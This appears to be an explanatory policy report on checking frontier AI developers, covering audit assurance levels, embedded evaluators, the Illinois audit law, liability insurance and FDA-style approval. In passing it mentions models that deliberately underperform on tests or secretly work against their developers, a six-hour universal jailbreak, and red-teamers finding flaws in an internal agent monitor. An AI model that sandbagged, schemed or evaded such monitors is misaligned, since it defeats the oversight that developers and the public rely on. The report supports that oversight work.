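A wider audit is also harder to do accurately. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who wrote the proposal with many others, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Auditing the whole company covers places that a narrower audit would miss, but it does not improve the individual tests.

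### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
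| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

To see what changes from one level to the next, suppose a developer says that only a small approved group can use its strongest model without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

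At **AAL-1**, the auditors test one system through its API, the interface that other software uses to send it requests. They can try several versions of the model and switch the classifiers on and off. They also see a few internal documents and interview some key staff, but they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They could report that they found no reliable way past the classifiers on this version in three weeks of testing, but they could only repeat what the company told them about who can switch the classifiers off.

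According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first audits at this level was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received unredacted copies of the report and a draft internal review, got written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

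At **AAL-2**, the auditors draw mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and interviews with staff across the company. They repeat some of the company's own tests, look for signs that the model deliberately underperforms, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. In the example, they could also report that they had read a sample of the records of who received unprotected access, and that everyone in the sample had proper approval.

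Auditors still have to assume that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If 5 of 200 access records are improper and the auditors read 20 at random, they have a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. They would have to read 90 to cut that chance to 5%.

At AAL-3, the auditors can examine any system or decision and have full access to every model. They stay for years, monitor the company's systems automatically and review major decisions as the company makes them. They could report that no unapproved person had used an unprotected copy of the model during the year, and they would learn quickly if that changed. This conclusion depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent and on the monitoring equipment working as intended, so a company that had tampered with the equipment could still fool them.

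At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Several teams, chosen independently of one another, make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. They could say that the claim about the classifiers would hold even if the company had tried to hide an unprotected copy from them. The remaining risk is a method of evasion, or a flaw in the cryptography, that nobody yet knows about. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

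They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

The main difficulty with both levels is proving that auditors have missed nothing. One employee can switch off a safeguard or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could look for hidden work by accounting for all the company's computing power. But Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so tracing 99% of it would still leave about $90 million unexplained, far more than it would cost to retrain a model to ignore its safety rules. Both levels also need continuous monitoring and ways to protect the secrets it would expose, but the technology for these does not yet work at the necessary scale.

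### Keeping secrets during an audit

The information an auditor most needs is often what a company most wants to keep from competitors and spies. Companies in other industries already handle this problem. Before a merger, for instance, a company may have a "clean team" study the other company's confidential records and keep that team out of business decisions the records could influence. An AI developer could likewise have auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. It could also divide the most sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it. Dividing the material makes it harder to notice when parts that are safe separately are unsafe together, so Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit.

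Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A company that sees them can train its model to pass, so the tests should run where the company can neither watch nor influence them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Companies could also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data, but these still take too much computing power for large models.

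Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. Otherwise a developer could get a better audit result by hiding unfavorable evidence.

### When findings expire

An AI audit can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and to expire when one of them changes. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing settings automatically.

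Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes what can happen without such a rule. The UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so its finding covered only safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, not the ones customers received.

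### Audits in Illinois and the White House Accord

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the act with the laws of California and New York, which rely on what developers report about themselves.

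The Illinois law comes close to requiring audits of the whole company. According to BillTrack50, a developer's framework has to cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have shown expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts. They assess the company's internal controls and whether it "substantially" complies with the law. The public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general all receive a summary and a redacted report.

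These are compliance audits, so a developer that follows a weak policy on internal use could pass. Because they take place once a year, they will also miss many changes to models and safeguards unless auditors monitor the company between audits. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would override the law.

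At the federal level, companies have so far only made a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

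Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording lets the company decide how its controls should operate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit of a single system. The board committee is the more useful part of the accord because it gives the auditor someone to report to other than the managers whose work is being checked.

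### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside testers already received unreleased models and versions without safeguards under OpenAI's 2025 terms. An embedded evaluator could also follow training, question staff and see how the company makes decisions.

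The two companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. One idea for preventing leaks was to have the company's employees observe the embedded teams. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also show the company how evaluators test its models, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent.

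Anthropic announced its first detailed arrangement, with the outside evaluator METR, on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

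METR's access goes well beyond AAL-1, but unlike an AAL-3 auditor, it isn't allowed to examine whatever it chooses. Brundage and colleagues mention embedded auditors as a simple way to achieve the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 needs, and bank and nuclear regulators already use them.

OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
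- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. By the auditing proposal's reasoning, METR's study of one training run, however good, provides little information about the others.

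Interviews are a particular weakness. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the firings may make employees reluctant to talk to auditors, and an AAL-2 audit depends on employees describing how the company really works.

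Narrow projects can still find real problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### Too few auditors

The organisations that would do this work are tiny compared with the companies they would check. AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of $13 million on compute and infrastructure about every six hours. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

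"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that employee-level access brings as many documents as an employee receives, and that a small team will spend most of its time keeping up with them. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell still prefers six people to none, but he wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

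Too few people understand frontier models and work outside the companies that build them. Money for the audits themselves should not be an obstacle, since an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost Anthropic about as much as half an hour of computing. To find enough experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire security testers, university researchers and staff from accounting firms, who could earn extra income this way. They also want formal training and accreditation, automated checks, and public reports at least every quarter on how much audit capacity exists. Governments could then raise their demands as capacity grows, because auditors might cut corners if required to do more than they can.

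Illinois has in effect adopted that approach by waiting until 2028. But the quickest ways to add staff can compromise independence. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Accenture can hire far faster than a nonprofit, but it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Many experts also own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let specialists on the team hold them if they disclose it.

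The companies' fear of leaks reduces capacity further. Reuters reports that another measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Placing six evaluators at each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would then require 54 different people. The measure would also slow the spread of good safety practices between companies, which is one of the benefits Brundage and colleagues expect from auditing.

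### What happens after an auditor finds a problem

Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also describes a CDT paper she co-wrote, which warns that companies could capture their auditors and that the rules could shut out smaller competitors. It adds that the industry's proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

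Brundage and colleagues largely agree with her main point. They write that auditing does not replace regulation and that it needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them. Existing laws contain few such standards and mostly require companies to have their own policies. An auditor may therefore find a serious danger even though the company has broken no rule. In the earlier example, the auditors might discover that 400 people have approved access to the unprotected model. The developer's claim about a small group would be false, but nobody could order the developer to revoke anyone's access unless a law or the company's framework set a limit.

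To prevent capture, they propose a nonprofit body that would audit the auditors under government-approved standards and could revoke the auditors' accreditation. It is modeled on the board that the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. They offer less on civil rights. The audits would cover some harms short of catastrophe, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm, but discrimination is not among their examples.

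Under this proposal, outside pressure is meant to make companies act on the findings. Governments could require audits by law or refuse to buy AI systems from unaudited developers. Business customers could insist on audits too. Brundage expects insurers to be especially important, since they could demand an audit before covering an AI developer or a company that depends on its models.

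## The case for insurers as verifiers

An insurer that asks for an audit has reason to want an accurate one, because it pays the claims if the audit is wrong. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, builds a system of regulation on that incentive. He objects to licensed verifiers that developers choose and pay, because those verifiers have a reason to be lenient. He would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which compensates people the developer harms, and leave the checking to the insurers.

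The government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, as it does for other kinds of insurance. It would not have to judge which models are safe. Insurers could hire the same specialists a licensed verifier would, or pay an outside evaluator that answers to them instead of to the developer.

Using insurers as verifiers works only where courts hold developers liable, because otherwise the insurers have no claims to pay. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law and AI's comments on that draft, makes this point in arguing that insurance alone would not make companies pay for the harm they cause.

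### From premium to safer conduct

Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover and keeps its model weights on poorly protected servers. Each year it has a 2% chance of a theft that leads to claims for the full amount. Better security would cost $4 million a year and halve that chance, reducing expected claims from $20 million to $10 million a year.

An insurer that wrongly assumed the security was good would charge $10 million too little, so it gains by spending $1 million on an inspection. It can then offer a premium $10 million lower if the developer improves its security. The developer accepts and saves $6 million. The regulator never needs to know what the security costs, because the developer itself compares that cost with the reduction in its premium.

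Insurers can also refuse cover or make it depend on particular precautions. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, identify seven ways in which liability insurers act like regulators, including by designing contracts and handling claims. Weil expects policies to run for a year and to cover the whole company instead of a single model. A new frontier training run or a decision to let users download a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

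### The highway-safety comparison

Weil's main example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, and the insurers that pay the claims fund the institute to rate cars, partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The institute was founded in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have shaped car design for decades, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

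An AI developer, however, would choose its own insurer and would tend to prefer the one with the lowest estimate of its risk, whereas carmakers do not choose who rates their cars for insurers. Insurers could copy the institute more closely by jointly funding a laboratory to test every developer's models.

Car crashes are also common, so an insurer that misjudges a car soon finds out from the claims. Like a poor licensed verifier, an insurer that ignored the risk of a rare AI disaster could go many years before its mistake showed. Meanwhile, its lower premiums would win customers from more careful insurers. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect extreme and improbable catastrophes. For those, he proposes mandatory disclosure of insurers' risk assessments, liability for false ones, and some continued public oversight.

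### Insuring a trillion-dollar harm

Limited liability is the main economic reason to make insurance compulsory. Suppose a developer with $100 billion to lose has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million to the developer, which cannot lose more than its $100 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

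Now suppose the law requires $200 billion of cover and insurers price it accurately. The safeguard reduces the premium by $100 million. If the law caps the developer's liability at the amount of its cover, the developer gains only that $100 million. If the developer also has to pay damages above the cover, it could still lose its own $100 billion, so the safeguard is worth $150 million to it. Either way, the developer would decline a safeguard that cost $200 million, although society would gain $300 million from it.

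No insurer sells $200 billion of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion commercially. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market but did not fund the research.) The table shows how much the safeguard is worth to the developer, in millions of dollars a year, at different amounts of cover.

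| Compulsory cover | Developer also liable above the cover | Liability capped at the cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | n/a |
| $2 billion | 51 | 1 |
| $20 billion | 60 | 10 |
| $200 billion | 150 | 100 |
| $1 trillion | 500 | 500 |

At $20 billion, compulsory insurance adds only $10 million to the developer's incentive. With a cap, the developer would have less reason to buy the safeguard than if it had no insurance at all. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends capping AI developers' liability, on the model of nuclear power. In his later article, he concedes that a cap could make developers less careful, but doubts they would do much more for safety once possible damages were already very high.

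Insurance works much better when the policy covers all of the harm. The developer in the discussion of Fryer's two tracks expected to pay only $20 million for a possible $20 billion disaster. An accurate premium for $20 billion of cover would be $200 million, the full expected harm.

Trout thinks a $20 billion judgment would probably bankrupt the smaller AI startups but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He bases the case for insuring these larger companies on other problems, such as overconfident founders and a race for customers. If a developer believes its risk is a tenth of what it really is, a premium based on the insurer's estimate can correct the developer's plans, even if the developer could pay every claim itself.

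### What insurers offer in 2026

The cover available today is far below these amounts. CSIS reports that AI-specific policies usually pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in total cover. In the example, that much cover would add $150,000 a year to the value of a safeguard worth $500 million to society.

Weil argues that developers have too little reason to insure against harms they could never pay for. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the biggest companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report). If he is right, a legal duty to buy insurance would not by itself make that cover available. Anthropic similarly warns in its stock market prospectus that even the whole insurance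 industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

Most existing cover for AI is "silent", meaning that an ordinary business policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Insurers are now preparing to remove this cover. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed by insurers across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Many of these filings only give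 insurers the option to exclude AI, and Marsh, the largest insurance broker, says it will advise clients to leave insurers that do so.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have started to cover AI explicitly, though Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) notes that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some specialist AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. A policy with that exclusion would be of little use to a frontier developer, since nobody can fully explain its models.

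These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they also show how little insurers trust their own estimates. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions and to insist on explicit AI cover when buying from frontier developers.

### Pricing a risk without past claims

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but there are no past claims for AI catastrophes. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They need only a premium at which they are willing to offer coverage, and they can set it high when they know little about the risk.

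Trout's review of past catastrophes supports this only in part. Insurers coped fairly well with dangers they had recognised but could not measure, such as reactor accidents. They had not anticipated the terrorist attacks of September 2001 or the business closures during the pandemic, and both caused ruinous losses. Even nuclear insurance needed government pressure to get started. Trout would therefore require insurers to search systematically for new threats.

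A cautious price is also a poor measure of how safe a developer is. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. On a $300 million policy, that is $18 million to $30 million a year, while an accurate premium for the 1-in-1,000 risk would be $300,000. The policy would cover other dangers too, but much of the difference probably reflects uncertainty, so a safeguard that halved the risk might barely change the price. Weil sees a benefit in the charge for uncertainty, because a developer could reduce it by letting the insurer see more. That would narrow the information gap, though it would reward a developer for being easy to assess as well as for being safe.

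Losses that happen together are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will almost never owe more than $250 million. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not thousands of linked claims from one provider's error.

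Insurers also know less than their customers, so compulsory insurance passes the regulator's information problem on to them. CSIS considers this the most basic reason AI is hard to insure, because insurers cannot see how a customer uses AI or whether its safeguards exist. It recommends licensing independent verification organisations to give insurers that information, whereas Weil would have insurers take over the verifiers' role.

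### Whether insurers reduce risk or only price it

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. For example, suppose a safeguard would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that causes $20 billion in harm. An uninsured developer with $100 billion would reduce its expected losses by $10 million by adopting the safeguard. If a policy covers all of the harm, the developer gains nothing from the safeguard when the insurer cannot see it and leaves the premium unchanged.

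For a developer with only $2 billion in assets, the safeguard is worth $1 million without insurance, so insurance improves its incentive if the premium reflects more than a tenth of the reduction in risk. In general, when the policy covers the whole harm, the share of the risk reduction reflected in the premium has to exceed the developer's assets divided by the harm. Compulsory insurance is therefore most useful for developers whose assets are small compared with the damage they could do. For rich developers, it can weaken the incentive to add safeguards unless the inspection is very good.

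Legal scholars have argued for years about how often insurers make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* makes the classic case that insurers can do this better than governments because they gather information better. The evidence Trout collects is mixed, even for cars. One study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer, but another found strong signs that car insurance made drivers less careful. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it did little to reduce routine pollution or made it worse.

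Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that after more than twenty years, cyber insurance has done little to make companies more secure. Insurers rely on questionnaires that miss technical details, partly because customers would leave an insurer that inspected them more closely. Premiums depend mostly on a company's revenue or industry, so better security rarely reduces them. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, so they doubled or tripled many premiums when it came.

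Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid paying for harm rather than preventing it. After a cyberattack, the lawyers that insurers supply sometimes keep investigators from recording which safeguards failed, in case victims use the record in court. AI may offer more opportunities to avoid paying. If criminals write malware with a chatbot, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, in which case the developer's insurer will receive no claim.

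Trout answers that even crude pricing has some value. A premium that rises with the number of users makes a developer pay more for deploying a risky model widely, although it does not reward careful testing. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections, as many cyber insurers do. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start with laws that make companies report incidents, which would give governments and insurers the data they lack.

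*The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Avraham and Porat, raises a longer-term doubt. Each insurer gains when its own customers have fewer accidents, but the industry as a whole would have little to sell if the danger disappeared.

### Harms too large to insure

Weil thinks his case holds even if insurers do not cover the largest catastrophes. Protection against theft and better containment of models during tests would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe. He cites the breach of Hugging Face, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment led to a harm that insurers could cover. But not every precaution against catastrophe would reduce insured claims. Insurers usually exclude biological and nuclear harms, and an insurer that excludes biological harms has no financial reason to ask whether a developer's classifiers block help with biological weapons.

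Trout would therefore forbid such exclusions. He would require the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let them buy it from their own subsidiaries. Since he expects insurers to balk at policies much above $500 million, he wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which its customers own. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers to set up a joint pool.

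The idea of using insurers to check AI developers comes from nuclear power, as does the idea of developers insuring one another through a mutual. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers US reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a reason to insist on care, but they would also own the body that checks them. Trout warns that where courts judge a company by its industry's usual practice, a single insurer may prefer to keep standards low. He therefore favours strict liability, which would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had followed usual practice.

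US law also makes all reactor operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Suppose six developers, each with $100 billion to lose, similarly had to share the cost of damage above $20 billion of insurance cover. In the trillion-dollar example, the safeguard would still be worth $60 million to the developer that needed it, but it would also be worth $50 million to each of its five rivals, for a total of $310 million. Reactor operators had this duty from 1975, but according to Trout, they did not build an effective body to police one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island. Developers might also expect the government to rescue them if one company's disaster threatened to bankrupt the whole industry.

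Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the harm actually done, when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and the safeguard halves the chance of both. An uninsured developer would then have a 10% chance of a near miss each year, and a penalty of $9 billion for each, which it could afford, would add the missing $450 million to the safeguard's value. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the penalty would have to be $90 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. Courts would also have to estimate how close the catastrophe came, and developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses.

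Government could instead cover the losses that private insurers cannot. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, it shares the cost of extreme attacks, with total payouts limited to $100 billion a year. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI. A free backstop would help victims but give developers no new reason to be careful, so Trout has suggested that the government charge risk-based premiums. In the example, an accurate premium for the $980 billion above private cover would fall by $490 million when the developer installed the safeguard. Together with the $10 million saving on private cover, that would close the gap. But to set such a premium, the government would have to judge how dangerous each developer's models are, a task Weil wanted to leave to insurers.

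## The case for examination by the state

Under the sixth proposal, a public authority would itself examine each powerful model, judge how dangerous it is, and decide whether the developer may release it.

A government can demand evidence that a private verifier has to negotiate for. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with their embedded evaluators over what the evaluators could see and publish, and four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index did not answer its survey. A law can make access a condition of selling a model.

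Governments also have information they cannot share with most private testers. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a hacking method adds to an attacker's abilities, a tester needs to know what attackers can already do, and some of that information is classified. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

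Finally, a public authority can fail a model without losing a client. This can be true even when the companies it judges pay it fees. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the 1990s, but the law governs those fees, and a company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot hire a different regulator.

### How approval regulation works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. This definition excludes compulsory testing where the regulator cannot refuse approval, and licensing that requires no tests.

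American drug regulation is the usual example. A company tests a new molecule on animals, registers it with the FDA and then runs trials on people. Phase I checks whether the drug is toxic to healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III check whether it is safe and effective in patients. The FDA follows the trials as they happen. The company then submits its results and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether to allow the drug to be sold. After approval, the FDA can still demand more trials, change the warnings or take the drug off the market.

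Congress built this system in response to deaths. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that it had tested only for flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, compares frontier AI today with medicine just before the 1937 disaster.

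The power to refuse approval makes companies test more. Suppose a developer thinks its model is 80% likely to be safe and would launch it, but the regulator requires 95%. A safe model always passes a particular test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. One pass raises the probability of safety to 89%, two raise it to 94% and three to 97%. The developer therefore runs three tests, and would have run none without the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier developers, which replace their models often, would have a similar reason to cooperate.

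*Certified Safe* adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft:

1. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, estimates how its capabilities will develop and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile, it lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
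3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator states how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place afterwards.

One requirement might be that expert attackers fail to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours.

The process starts before training because a model can do harm before its release. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, a drug that fails its trials goes unused, but a thief can copy an unreleased model.

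### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would work. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or its customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. The regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. It also has trouble combining evidence, because a thousand patients who take one drug are easier to compare than a thousand companies that have each adapted a model differently. These companies may also lack the staff and the information about the model's training that they need to test it properly.

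Drug regulators usually know what might go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely it is. An AI regulator may recognize a danger but be unable to estimate its probability, or may not think of the danger at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the harshest rule whenever someone can imagine a catastrophe.

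Even the FDA has trouble making companies keep testing drugs after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

Approval also works only if the regulator can find companies that avoid it. Large training runs need so much computing power that data centres could report them, but more efficient training methods would make runs easier to hide. A developer could also use an unapproved model internally, and *Certified Safe* lists this among the main problems with its own scheme.

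Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They think better tests and experience with other rules could supply some of the missing conditions. Private verifiers also face the question of how much any test can establish before release.

### Why a tax on harm is not enough

Instead of deciding which models to approve, a government could make developers pay for the harm their models cause, a charge economists call a Pigouvian tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this tax can fail even if a developer can pay in full. Developers may honestly believe that their models are safer than the regulator thinks, and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

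The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release an AI system to everyone or try it on some users. The more users the trial includes, the more likely it is to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

Suppose the system has 100 million possible users. It is worth $10 per period to each of them, and the developer charges the full $10. Each user causes the public no harm if the system is safe and $40 of harm per period if it is not. The regulator thinks the system is 50% likely to be safe, so it expects $20 of harm per user per period. The developer thinks it is 90% likely to be safe, so it expects $4.

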